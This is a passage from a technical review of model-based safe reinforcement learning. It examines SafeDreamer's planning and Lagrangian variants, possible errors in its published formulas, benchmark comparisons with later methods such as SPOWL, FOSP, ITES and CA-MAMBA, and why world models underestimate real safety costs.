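A cost of 1 becomes 0.69 on this scale and a cost of 100 becomes 4.6. A target between two bins divides its probability between them. With bins at the whole numbers, 0.69 would put 31% on the bin at 0 and 69% on the bin at 1.

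SafeDreamer's method for converting these probabilities back into one number can underestimate costs. The published formula averages on the compressed scale and then expands the result. Suppose a state leads to a total cost of either 0 or 20, with equal chances, so the true average is 10. The compressed values are 0 and 3.04, and their average, 1.52, expands to only 3.6. DreamerV3's formula expands the bins before averaging, which gives the correct 10. SafeDreamer's formula understates rewards in the same way, but underestimating an uncertain danger is more worrying.

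### Three ways to use the predictions

Huang and colleagues call the variants OSRP (online safety-reward planning), OSRP-Lag and BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning), where "Lag" stands for Lagrangian.

| Variant | What chooses the action | Where cost enters | What moves the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | a planner, at every decision | a pass-or-fail test on each plan | no multiplier |
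| OSRP-Lag | a planner, at every decision | the same test, then a price on long-term cost | the cost of real episodes |
| BSRP-Lag | a trained actor | a price on long-term cost during training | imagined cost |

### OSRP and the constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for a good plan by repeatedly drawing a batch of random plans, keeping the best few, called the elites, and drawing the next batch from a distribution centred on them. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a limit on the expected cost over trajectories of finite length. Their method does not need a safe policy to start from, and the fallback in step 4 below shows how a search can begin without one.

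Wen and Topcu's method searches over policies. As *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes a version of it, the algorithm tries out each sampled policy in the environment, ranks the policies by their constraint violations, and compares rewards only among those that have none. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the idea to choose sequences of actions inside a learned model. OSRP does the same at every decision:

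1. Start with a bell curve for each of the next 15 actions.
2. Sample 500 plans from these curves and run each plan through the world model.
3. Add up each plan's predicted cost, scale it up to the length of an episode and compare it with the budget. Plans below the budget pass.
4. If enough plans pass, rank them by predicted reward. If too few pass, ignore reward and rank all the plans by predicted cost, lowest first.
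5. Take the top plans as elites, and set the new bell curves to their mean and standard deviation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been six rounds, draw one plan from the final curves, execute its first action and start again.

Suppose the hospital robot is partway through a 150-second trip, with a budget of 2 seconds of close passing, when a patient comes out of a doorway. In this small example, the planner samples five plans, requires at least two that meet the safety constraint, and keeps two elites.

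| Plan for the next 15 seconds | Predicted cost | Scaled to the trip | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| Squeeze past | 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Wait, then pass at a distance | 0.1 | 1 | 7 |
| Turn into a side corridor | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Stand still | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

Three plans pass, and the two with the highest rewards, waiting and turning off, become the elites. If a second patient then appears, the predicted cost of waiting rises to 0.6 and that of turning off to 2. Only standing still now passes, so the planner ranks the plans by predicted cost alone and keeps the two lowest, standing still and waiting. Waiting fails the test, with a scaled cost of 6, but it still influences the next round. The planner is now looking for the least dangerous plan it can find, and it can return to the task once later rounds produce enough plans that pass.

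A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward of unsafe plans and keep a single ranking. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) explains why this works less well close to danger. Suppose the algorithm keeps 50 elites but only 20 of the sampled plans are safe. With a penalty, at least 30 of the elites are unsafe and shift the mean towards unsafe plans, so the next batch contains even more of them. The robust method computes the mean from the 20 safe plans alone. SafeDreamer falls between the two methods because its fallback can fill the remaining places with unsafe plans, but it chooses those with the lowest predicted cost.

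At the end of the search, the algorithm draws a new plan and executes an action from it without testing the plan. This can be unsafe, because if some elites pass the patient on the left and others on the right, their mean goes straight towards her. If this happens before the last round, later rounds can correct it, because they test every plan they sample.

OSRP also trains an actor that maximises reward and ignores cost. In tasks where the input is a short list of sensor readings, this actor adds 25 plans to the 500 sampled ones. In tasks with camera images, it adds none, so every plan comes from the bell curves.

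OSRP can respond when an obstacle moves because it replans at each decision. It also needs no multiplier, so the oscillation described in the previous section cannot occur. Its drawback is computing time, since six rounds of 500 plans with 15 steps each require 45,000 predicted steps before each action.

### What the planning test lets through

Let $\hat{J}_H$ be a plan's predicted cost over $H$ steps and $L$ the length of an episode. A plan passes if

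$$\frac{\hat{J}_H}{H}\, L < b$$

With $H = 15$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $b = 2$, a plan's predicted cost has to be below $15 \times 2 / 1{,}000 = 0.03$. Even one predicted unit of cost scales up to about 67, far over the budget of 2. If the cost head outputs an average over possible outcomes, a 3% chance of one unit is enough to rule a plan out.

This calculation depends on the unit of $L$, which Huang and colleagues define only as the episode length. The agent repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 simulator steps contains 250 decisions, and a plan of 15 decisions covers 60 simulator steps. In the training pseudocode, the agent makes one decision in each of the $L$ steps, which suggests that $L$ is 250. The limit on a plan would then be 0.12 instead of 0.03.

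The right value of $L$ depends on how the log records cost. If it adds up the cost of the four repeated steps, $L$ should be 250, and a value of 1,000 would make the test four times too strict. If it keeps the cost of only one of the four, 1,000 gives the right total. With a budget of 2, the choice makes little difference to visible dangers, because one predicted unit of cost scales up to 67 with $L = 1{,}000$ or 17 with $L = 250$, and the plan fails either way. With a budget of 25, the usual value on these benchmarks, the same plan would fail with $L = 1{,}000$ and pass with $L = 250$.

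The aim is zero cost, but the budget is 2.0 because, as Huang and colleagues explain, a trained cost head predicts a very small positive cost even when the agent is completely safe. With a budget of zero, no plan would pass, so the planner would always use its fallback and rank plans by cost alone, regardless of how well they do the task. The budget of 2.0 allows for the cost head's noise by permitting an average false cost of 0.002 per step, or 0.008 if $L$ is 250. In their vision tasks, agents with this budget have real costs close to zero.

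A CMDP lets the hospital robot use its 2 seconds of close passing wherever they gain the most reward, but the planning test does not. Squeezing past a patient for one second fails the test, even though it uses only half of the trip's budget, because the test extrapolates from the next 15 seconds to the whole trip. The test also ignores how much of the budget the robot has already used, so the limit doesn't loosen after two minutes without coming near anyone or tighten after the robot exceeds its budget. OSRP therefore suits tasks in which people want no cost at all, but it keeps the robot from making full use of any cost they deliberately allow.

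### Computing cost from reconstructed observations

In tasks where the input is a short list of sensor readings, SafeDreamer judges plans by applying a written cost rule to the future readings that the world model predicts, instead of using the cost head. For the hospital robot, the model would predict that the nearest patient is 1.2 metres away, and the rule would assign a cost of 1 to any distance below one metre and 0 to the rest.

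Such a rule gives exactly zero when the predicted distance is safe, so there is no noise to allow for, and Huang and colleagues set the budget to zero in these tasks. The test must then accept a cost equal to the budget, although the paper prints a strict inequality. The published code has a separate configuration for this version, and its saved model is about a fifteenth the size of those for camera images.

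The rule also stays readable. A ward manager can look up the one-metre limit and ask for a metre and a half, and engineers can change the number without retraining a cost head. A cost head stores the limit only in its weights, which are learned from examples labelled under the old rule. Calculating cost from the predictions also makes faults easier to trace. If the robot comes too close, engineers can check whether the model predicted the wrong distance or the rule had the wrong threshold.

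The method works only if the observations contain what the rule needs. A camera image does not include a value for the distance to the nearest patient, so a vision system would need another component to estimate it, and that component would make its own errors. A small error near the threshold can also change the cost abruptly. If the true distance is 0.95 metres and the model predicts 1.05, the rule assigns zero cost.

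### OSRP-Lag and its capped multiplier

OSRP's test leaves out the cost critic, so it accepts a plan that ends just short of a crowd of patients. OSRP-Lag keeps the test and the fallback, but when enough plans pass, it ranks them by

$$\hat{J}_R - \lambda_p\,\hat{J}_C$$

where $\hat{J}_R$ and $\hat{J}_C$ are the TD($\lambda$) estimates of long-term reward and cost. The cost critic therefore influences only the choice among plans that already look safe in the short run.

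After each episode, a PID rule of the kind Stooke and colleagues proposed updates the multiplier from that episode's real cost. This protects OSRP-Lag when the planner's predictions are wrong, because the multiplier rises whenever the real cost exceeds the budget, even if the cost head missed the danger. However, the multiplier only increases the penalty on cost that the model predicts, so it makes the agent more careful in general without identifying the missed danger.

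Huang and colleagues cap the multiplier at 0.1. The proportional term's coefficient is also 0.1, so a single episode that exceeds the budget by 1 can take the multiplier from zero to its cap. Since contact with obstacles usually adds cost in whole units, the multiplier probably behaves more like an on/off switch than a gradual adjustment. Their command for evaluating a saved OSRP-Lag agent starts the multiplier at the cap.

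Capping the multiplier departs from the theory behind it, which requires that the multiplier can rise as far as necessary. In the two-route example of the previous section, the right multiplier was 1.2. At 0.1, the fast route would be worth $10 - 0.5 = 9.5$ against 4 for the slow one, and the robot would take the fast route every time. OSRP-Lag can use a low cap because it enforces the constraint mainly through the planning test. The cap also limits the damage when the cost critic is wrong, which may be why OSRP-Lag has one.

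The cost critic may well overstate danger if OSRP-Lag uses the same reward-driven actor as OSRP. Critics learn from rollouts that the actor generates, so this one would predict what would happen if an agent that ignores cost took over after the plan. This fits Huang and colleagues' observation that OSRP-Lag is more cautious than OSRP in a task crowded with obstacles, which they attribute to the cost critic. A designer might choose OSRP-Lag for such environments, where the danger often lies beyond the planning horizon.

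### An error in the printed PID rule

The integral term in Huang and colleagues' pseudocode differs from the original. With $J_C^k$ as the cost of episode $k$, the two versions are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Stooke and colleagues:}\quad & I^k = \max\big(0,\; I^{k-1} + (J_C^k - b)\big) \\ \text{SafeDreamer, as printed:}\quad & I^k = \max\big(0,\; I^{k-1} + \max(0,\; J_C^k - J_C^{k-1})\big)\end{aligned}$$

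The printed version replaces the running sum of excesses with one of increases in cost from one episode to the next, whether or not the cost exceeds the budget. These increases are never negative, so the sum can never fall.

Suppose the budget is 2 and episode costs alternate between 0 and 1, so the agent never exceeds the budget. Under the original rule, the integral and the multiplier both stay at zero. Under the printed rule, the integral grows by 1 every two episodes. With SafeDreamer's constants, the multiplier reaches its cap of 0.1 within about 60 episodes and stays there.

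The printed rule also fails in the opposite case. If every episode has a cost of 2.5, the cost exceeds the budget each time but stops increasing after the first episode, so the integral stops growing too. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term to eliminate such steady violations.

The most likely explanation is a misprint, since Huang and colleagues write that their update is consistent with the original method. The low cap would also hide much of the difference, because an excess of 1 sets the multiplier to 0.1 under either rule. But anyone who implements OSRP-Lag from the paper should use the original line.

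### BSRP-Lag

Planning at every decision may take too long for a robot that has to react quickly. BSRP-Lag moves the work into training and uses the imagined rollouts to train a safe actor to maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[R^{\lambda}(s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big] - \Psi\big(C^{\lambda}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

$R^{\lambda}$ is the TD($\lambda$) estimate of reward, $\mathrm{H}$ is a small bonus for acting randomly, and $\Psi$ is the augmented Lagrangian penalty from the previous section, which SafeDreamer adopts from LAMBDA. After training, each decision requires only a quick update of the robot's internal state and one pass through the actor.

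The loss printed in the paper would not train the actor to do this, because it puts both estimates inside a stop-gradient, so only the bonus for randomness would affect the actor. Hafner and colleagues also stop the gradient through the reward estimate, but they multiply it by the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, which makes actions with better-than-expected results more likely. An implementation of BSRP-Lag needs the same factor.

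The update rule raises the penalty coefficient $\mu$, which multiplies the squared term, to at least 1 at the first step and then multiplies it by $1 + \nu$ at each later step. If the $\nu$ printed as $5^{-9}$ means $5 \times 10^{-9}$, $\mu$ then grows by only half a percent over a million updates. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.01, and each update changes it by roughly the imagined cost minus the budget.

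BSRP-Lag's budget is also tighter than it looks. Huang and colleagues compare it with the sum of the cost estimates over the rollout, instead of their average, to bring the real cost closer to zero. Each estimate already covers all the future cost from its state, so the sum counts the same danger up to 15 times. A budget of 2 on the sum is equivalent to about 0.13 on the average estimate. If cost arrives at a steady rate, that corresponds to 0.0004 per decision, or about 0.1 over an episode of 250 decisions. BSRP-Lag can even work with a budget of exactly zero on some tasks, though it then needs more data. False costs from the cost head are less of an obstacle here than in OSRP, because they increase the penalty on cost without removing reward from the objective.

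The main advantage of BSRP-Lag is speed, but training in advance can also produce skills that a short search misses. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a box best by wedging its head into a gap in the middle. BSRP-Lag learned this technique, while both planning variants struggled to find it. OSRP earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, where replanning helps. Huang and colleagues suggest that BSRP-Lag fits static surroundings that demand precise movements. A planner would therefore seem better suited to a hospital corridor full of walking patients, if the robot can compute fast enough.

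BSRP-Lag updates its multiplier using imagined cost, whereas OSRP-Lag uses the cost of real episodes. Suppose the hospital robot's model predicts 2 seconds of close passing per trip, exactly the budget, but the robot actually spends 3. OSRP-Lag would raise its multiplier after the first trip, but BSRP-Lag would not change its multiplier until retraining on the new trips had corrected the cost head.

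## What the experiments show

SafeDreamer and most of the papers that followed it ran their tests in Safety-Gymnasium, a library of simulated robot tasks that return a cost as well as a reward at every step. SafeDreamer usually ends training with a low cost, but how much of the task it still completes varies across experiments, from nearly all of it to none.

### Robots, hazards and standing still

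Huang and colleagues describe three of the robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car steers by running its two powered wheels at different speeds, and Racecar steers and accelerates like a real car. Some later tests add Doggo and Ant, legged robots that are much harder to control.

In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked target, and a new target appears each time it arrives. In Push, it moves a box to the target, and in Button, it presses whichever button is lit. The robot earns a reward for each success and for getting closer. Each environment's name combines the robot, the task and the difficulty level, so PointGoal2 is the Point robot doing the Goal task with more obstacles than in PointGoal1.

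The agent incurs a cost when it enters a hazard (a marked area of the floor), hits a pillar, touches or moves a vase, or touches a gremlin (a moving obstacle in the Button task). The tests add these into a single cost.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot starts in a clear area. Huang and colleagues point out that it can therefore satisfy the constraint by not moving. A low cost is hard to interpret without the reward. Their ranking rule only partly accounts for this. It places every agent that meets the constraint above every agent that breaks it, and uses reward to rank those that meet it. A motionless robot would come last among the agents that meet the constraint, but still ahead of a useful one that slightly breaks it.

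Even this trivial solution is hard for learning algorithms to find. Huang and colleagues report that earlier methods needed a great many updates to reach zero cost and never reached it on some tasks.

### SafeDreamer's own results

The main experiment covers five tasks in which the agent receives only camera images: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. Huang and colleagues trained each agent for 2 million steps and repeated each experiment five times. BSRP-Lag, the SafeDreamer variant that trains its actor on imagined rollouts, earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which optimizes only reward, while keeping cost close to zero.

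One of the baselines planned with the same constrained search as OSRP but used the true simulator instead of a learned world model, so it made no prediction errors. It still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles of PointButton1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a cost critic, without which it could not account for anything beyond its 15-step horizon. That can't be the whole explanation, because OSRP's safety test also leaves out the cost critic, and OSRP did well on this task. The number of plans sampled may matter as much. The simulator-based planner sampled only 150 in each round, against OSRP's 500, because simulating each plan takes a lot of computation.

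Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag in three driving simulators:

| Simulator | What incurs cost | Agent | Task result | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | a skidding wheel | SafeDreamer | reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| | | DreamerV3 | reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | barriers and track fences | SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| | | DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.36 |
| MetaDrive | a collision or leaving the road | SafeDreamer | arrived in 10 of 10 tests | 2.2 |
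| | | PPO with a penalty in the reward | arrival rate 72% | 14.1 |

In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer almost stops skidding after only 200,000 training steps and earns just 1.5% less reward than DreamerV3. In FormulaOne, it earns 21% less. Because DreamerV3 isn't trained to reduce safety violations, these comparisons show how much the constraint reduces harm and reward, but not whether another safe method would have done better.

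The MetaDrive car learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense and to move on when it thinned. It arrived every time, but still spent about two steps per trip in a collision or off the road. Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road, changing only the positions of the other vehicles. The baseline, PPO, is a standard algorithm that learns without a world model. Its poor result fits the earlier argument against putting a fixed penalty into the reward, but the lack of a world model could also explain it.

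Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer with parts removed or altered. When they stopped training the world model to reconstruct its observations, the safety cost in PointGoal1 did not fall. In PointGoal2, the cost fell further when they used a larger code for the current time step. Both results suggest that the agent's safety depends on how much detail about its surroundings the model's internal state retains.

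### Baselines at a budget of 2

Huang and colleagues cut the baselines' budgets from the usual 25 to 2, to match SafeDreamer's in the vision tasks. They also made some changes that favoured the baselines, such as enlarging the networks of the methods without a world model from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512.

Testing every method at a budget of 2 is a fair way to compare which can reach almost zero cost, but it shows little about which is best at a budget of 25. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) ran PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, at budgets of 25 and 2. On PointGoal1, the tighter budget lowered its cost from 19.7 to 13.5 and its reward from 14.5 to 8.5. On PointPush1, reward fell from 4.4 to 1.5 while cost rose from 24.2 to 33.5, although the runs vary enough that the rise could be chance.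 At a budget of 2, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on five of seven tasks and got almost no reward on the other two. The low budget therefore exposes a real weakness in some older methods, but it also makes them look worse at the task than they normally are.

A budget of 2 also sets different limits for different agents. BSRP-Lag sums cost estimates in a way that makes its effective budget about 0.1 per episode. Suppose a baseline meets its budget exactly, averaging 2, while another agent averages 0.12. The second agent has 94% less cost, though both have done what their designers asked. Some of the actual baselines did worse than this. Huang and colleagues report that methods such as Safe SLAC got stuck at a cost they couldn't reduce further. But a percentage reduction alone doesn't show whether a baseline broke its limit or had no reason to go lower.

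### The cost of getting there

Huang and colleagues measure the finished policy over ten episodes with learning switched off. They also report the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, which can differ greatly from the finished policy's cost. In Latyshev and colleagues' tests, SafeDreamer finished PointGoal2 with a cost of zero, but its cost rate was 0.0221, or about 110,000 units of cost over 5 million steps. TD-MPC2, a world-model agent that ignores cost, would have accumulated about 820,000. SafeDreamer avoided most of the violations, but a hospital that trained a robot this way in its corridors would still have exposed patients to many close passes.

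Training first on recorded data could reduce this number. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model and a policy on recordings before the agent practises in the environment. During practice, FOSP freezes the old policy and trains a new one. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent picks one at random, favouring the one with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. FOSP also estimates the probability of any future violation from each state. As this probability rises, training gives less weight to reward and more to reducing cost.

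The FOSP experiments covered five camera-based tasks with five runs each, using 1 million steps of training on recordings and 500,000 steps of practice. FOSP ended with an average reward of 16.6 and an average cost of 0.54, compared with 12.5 and 1.01 for SafeDreamer given the same recordings and amount of practice. FOSP's reward was higher on every task, but its lower average cost comes entirely from PointButton1, where its cost was 2.1 and SafeDreamer's was 4.5. Over the other four tasks, the average costs were about the same, at 0.15 for FOSP and 0.13 for SafeDreamer.

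Cao and colleagues also compare these results with PPO-Lagrangian, which had an average cost of 27.7 after 10 million steps. They followed the protocol of Ray and colleagues, who usually set the cost limit at 25, so PPO-Lagrangian probably had a limit of 25 and slightly exceeded it.

A world model trained on recordings still needs dangerous experience, because it can't learn to predict costs it has rarely seen. Cao and colleagues varied the mix of safe and unsafe recordings. Mostly safe recordings produced a policy with a high reward and frequent violations, while mostly unsafe ones produced a policy too cautious to explore. They attribute both results to a world model that predicts cost badly when its data are unbalanced. Their standard mix has equal parts of random, safe and unsafe driving. The safe third came from a SafeDreamer agent that had already trained for 1.5 million steps in the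 simulator, so many of the violations had happened before FOSP began to learn.

### Sixty tests on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tried FOSP on a real Franka arm, which had to touch a target without hitting the obstacles around it. A person steered the arm by hand to record 200 attempts, 50 of which touched an obstacle. After training on these recordings, the researchers tested the arm in three new situations: obstacles of a different shape, a target of a different shape, and more obstacles. They ran 20 tests in each situation, both before and after briefly fine-tuning on it.

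Before fine-tuning, the arm hit an obstacle in 32 of the 60 tests and reached the target in 18. Afterwards it hit an obstacle in 14 and reached the target in 35. This is a clear improvement from very little practice, but the arm still collided in nearly a quarter of the tests, whereas costs in the simulations were near zero. The fine-tuning itself was also unsafe, with a collision rate between 40% and 45%.

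These figures conflict with a statement in the paper's appendix that FOSP "can learn with zero constraint violations" on the arm. The statement accompanies pictures of example runs in which a fine-tuned SafeDreamer sometimes hits an obstacle and FOSP does not. Without collision counts for SafeDreamer, these examples can't establish which method is safer. The trial is still valuable because it is the only one in this group of studies that uses a physical robot.

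### When SafeDreamer is too cautious

Latyshev and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with their own system, SPOWL, which also combines a planner with a trained policy. SPOWL replaces the fixed budget in the planning test with one it recalculates at each decision. It simulates some trajectories that follow its trained policy, then searches for plans that do at least as well as the average of those trajectories on both reward and cost. It takes the best plan's first action if the critics also rate that action at least as good as the policy's own choice on both measures, and otherwise it takes the policy's choice.

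The moving threshold addresses a problem with the fixed one. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so a planner that uses the cost critic predicts a high cost for almost every plan. A low threshold then blocks exploration, so the agent learns very little. A high threshold lets the agent explore, but Latyshev and colleagues found that violations rose steeply as they raised the threshold.

They compared the systems on seven tasks after 5 million steps, with sensor readings as input. The table gives training cost as the average per 1,000 steps, which is the length of a full episode in Huang and colleagues' tests.

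| Task | Reward: SPOWL | Reward: SafeDreamer | Final cost: SPOWL | Final cost: SafeDreamer | Training cost: SPOWL | Training cost: SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 26.9 | 15.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
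| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 27.5 | 21.8 |

SPOWL earns more reward than SafeDreamer on every task, often several times as much. SafeDreamer has the lower final cost on five tasks and the lower training cost on five, but it earns almost no reward on three of the tasks where its final cost is at or near zero. Its zero cost on AntGoal1 doesn't show whether it behaves safely, because the software needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the Ant's episodes can end sooner. CarGoal1 is a more useful comparison. There, SPOWL earns nearly five times the reward at a cost of 1.0, within a budget of 2.

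SafeDreamer's result on PointGoal1 is hard to reconcile with other tests. Cao and colleagues ran its planning version on camera images and got a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 after a tenth as many steps, though sensor readings ought to be easier to learn from than images. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues changed the format of the sensor readings to help the world model and used a written rule to compute cost from the predicted readings. A rerun without these changes would probably do worse. The gap between these two tests of the same method is as large as many of the gaps between methods.

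The two groups also disagree on whether a world model should reconstruct its observations. SPOWL's model doesn't, and when Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction, reward fell and safety didn't improve. SafeDreamer's cost, however, stayed high without reconstruction. The inputs may explain the difference. A short list of sensor readings is already mostly useful information, while an image model with no reconstruction target might never learn to represent a small hazard.

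### Mazes that require a detour

The same three researchers, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), later tested longer tasks in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, ITES, divides the work between two policies. The upper policy chooses a nearby subgoal that a cost model rates as safe, and a Lagrange multiplier penalises subgoals when reaching them incurs a high safety cost. The lower policy steers towards the subgoal and learns from short imagined rollouts to avoid danger on the way. The world model therefore never has to predict far ahead, so its errors have less chance to accumulate.

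In two mazes, an Ant robot has to reach a goal and incurs cost for each step it spends too close to a wall. In a third task, a robot arm pushes an object around a hazardous area. Each result is an average over five runs:

| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | SafeDreamer success | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216.3 |
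| Pushing with an arm | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer completes none of the three tasks. It stays within the cost limit in two of them but exceeds it in the W-shaped maze. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the low costs in the C-shaped maze mainly to agents that stand still.

The robot may stop because of its reward rather than the constraint. The reward grows as the robot's straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, but the way round the wall leads away from the goal at first. An agent with only one policy therefore tends to stay where it is, and this could happen even without a constraint. The experiment is mainly evidence for dividing long tasks into short ones.

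ITES's safety record is also weaker than its averages suggest. Gorbov and colleagues write that it met its budget in every run, but report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 for the C-shaped maze. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with this average can't have a standard deviation that large.

Gorbov and colleagues' results on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 add no independent evidence about SafeDreamer, because its scores are identical to those in the SPOWL paper. They judge the agents against a cost budget of 40. On CarGoal1, ITES earns a reward of 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, and SafeDreamer earns 6.6 at a cost of zero. They conclude that SafeDreamer is too conservative for the task. But SafeDreamer is designed for almost zero cost, and it loses here because it doesn't use the budget of 40. The original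 comparison had the opposite problem, because it required methods usually run with a budget of 25 to meet a budget of 2.

### Teams that learn in imagination

Shmueli and Shperberg extended the approach to teams of agents and tested their system, CA-MAMBA, on battles in the computer game StarCraft. The cost is the number of units the team loses. If a battle ends with enemies still alive, the team's surviving units normally count as lost too, so it can't keep its cost low by refusing to fight.

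The CA-MAMBA experiments used 12 battle maps with two cost limits each, for 24 test cases, and most results were averaged over three runs. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than two methods without a world model in 23 cases and won more battles in 22. The better of those two methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian, typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to catch up. With 50 times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 cases. So the world model's advantage here is that it learns from fewer real steps, and this advantage disappears when real experience is easy to collect.

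Even so, CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 limits that allowed some losses. Neither it nor the other methods met any of the limits of zero after the same number of steps.

In simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, CA-MAMBA earned between 2.8 and 12 times as much reward as the other methods after 1 million steps. All the methods, including CA-MAMBA, ended within the cost limit of 25. The others had almost no cost because, as Shmueli and Shperberg note, they had not yet learned to move. CA-MAMBA's cost varied during training, and in one task it reached 83 after 800,000 steps before falling to 17.4 at the end.

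SafeDreamer controls a single agent and could not be compared directly, so Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA with SafeDreamer's rule, which updates the multiplier from imagined cost. On a map with eight units per side and a limit of zero losses, the team lost an average of 2.49 units with this rule and 2.05 when the multiplier was updated from the measured cost of real episodes. It won 95% of battles either way. With only three runs and standard deviations of about 0.4, the difference in losses could easily be due to chance.

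On this map, the size of the multiplier mattered much more than how the system found it. CA-MAMBA rescales its estimates so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight. With the multiplier fixed at 1, the team lost 1.75 units and won 97% of battles, at least as good as the results with either learned multiplier. At zero, the team lost 5.28 units and won only 63% of battles, so weighing cost also helped it win. At 5, the team avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. When a PID rule pushed the multiplier above 8, the team incurred the same cost and again won no battles.

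### The cost function these tests take as given

All these experiments score safety with the same cost function the agent trained on, which assumes no specification error. Shmueli and Shperberg say they constructed the casualty cost themselves. Cao and colleagues also had to define a cost for their robot arm, because no simulator supplied one. They counted cost from when the arm touched an obstacle until the obstacle stopped moving. Under that rule, a gentle push that makes a block slide for a long time gets a higher cost than a hard knock that barely shifts it.

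## When predicted cost and real cost come apart

Even if the hospital's written constraint is right, the robot can stay within its cost budget on every imagined trip and exceed it in the real corridor. Shmueli and Shperberg compared predicted and real cost late in training, and the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. With their usual multiplier, it underestimated the cost by 33% in StarCraft battles with eight units per side and by 35% in a simulated running task. The 35% is an average over three runs, in which the model underestimated the cost by 68%, 23% and 4%.

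### Why the predictions fall short

A cost head learns to predict danger only from recorded unsafe examples, which become rarer as training makes the agent safer. This problem arose in LAMBDA, and As et al. responded by giving unsafe examples more weight in the loss, as did Huang et al. Reweighting doesn't help if the log contains no unsafe examples.

A hazard can also be in the data but missing from the model's internal state. In the PointPush1 task, the box that the robot pushes blocks the camera's view of the goal, and LAMBDA hardly learned the task. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. The agent lost track of a goal rather than a hazard in that case, but the hospital robot could lose track of the patient behind the linen trolley in the same way.

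Errors also build up along a rollout, since each imagined step starts from the previous predicted state. In the StarCraft runs, this seems to have mattered much more than errors in the cost head. On recorded steps, the head's average error was under 1% of the real cost. But the cost critic's estimates were 7% to 8% lower for the next states that the model predicted than for the states it inferred from real observations, which means the predicted states were too safe. In the running task, the same measurements account for only a tenth of the gap between predicted and real cost, and the rest remains unexplained.

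Shmueli and Shperberg's model introduces another error for teams of agents because it draws each agent's next state independently. Suppose that when two robots meet at a doorway, one always gives way, and each does so half the time. Even if the model predicted each robot's behavior perfectly, it would have both drive on in a quarter of cases, and so would predict collisions that never happen.

The cost critic tends to underestimate future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to the way agents use the critic. An agent over its budget looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two manoeuvres both have a true future cost of 2, and the critic's estimate of each is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chances. Each estimate is right on average,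 but the lower of the two averages 1.5. The critic then learns from its own low estimates, so the error spreads to earlier states.

Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes, for both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, and found the estimates consistently too low. Their mathematical argument for neural-network policies is weaker evidence than these measurements, because it assumes that the critic already underestimates cost for the policy that would result from using the true costs.

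An optimiser makes all these errors worse by favouring plans that exploit them. Yarden As and colleagues describe this as a policy overfitting to the model's inaccuracies. Suppose the hospital robot samples 500 plans, of which 400 keep their distance from patients and earn a reward of at most 7, while 100 pass dangerously close to a patient and earn 8.5. If the cost head recognises all the safe plans and 95% of the dangerous ones, it marks five dangerous plans as safe, and those five rank above all the safe ones. The robot therefore picks a dangerous plan even though the cost head classifies 99% of the plans correctly.

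### An unsafe action with no predicted cost

Updating the multiplier from real cost looks like a cure for model error, but Shmueli and Shperberg give a counterexample with two actions, one step and a budget of zero:

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

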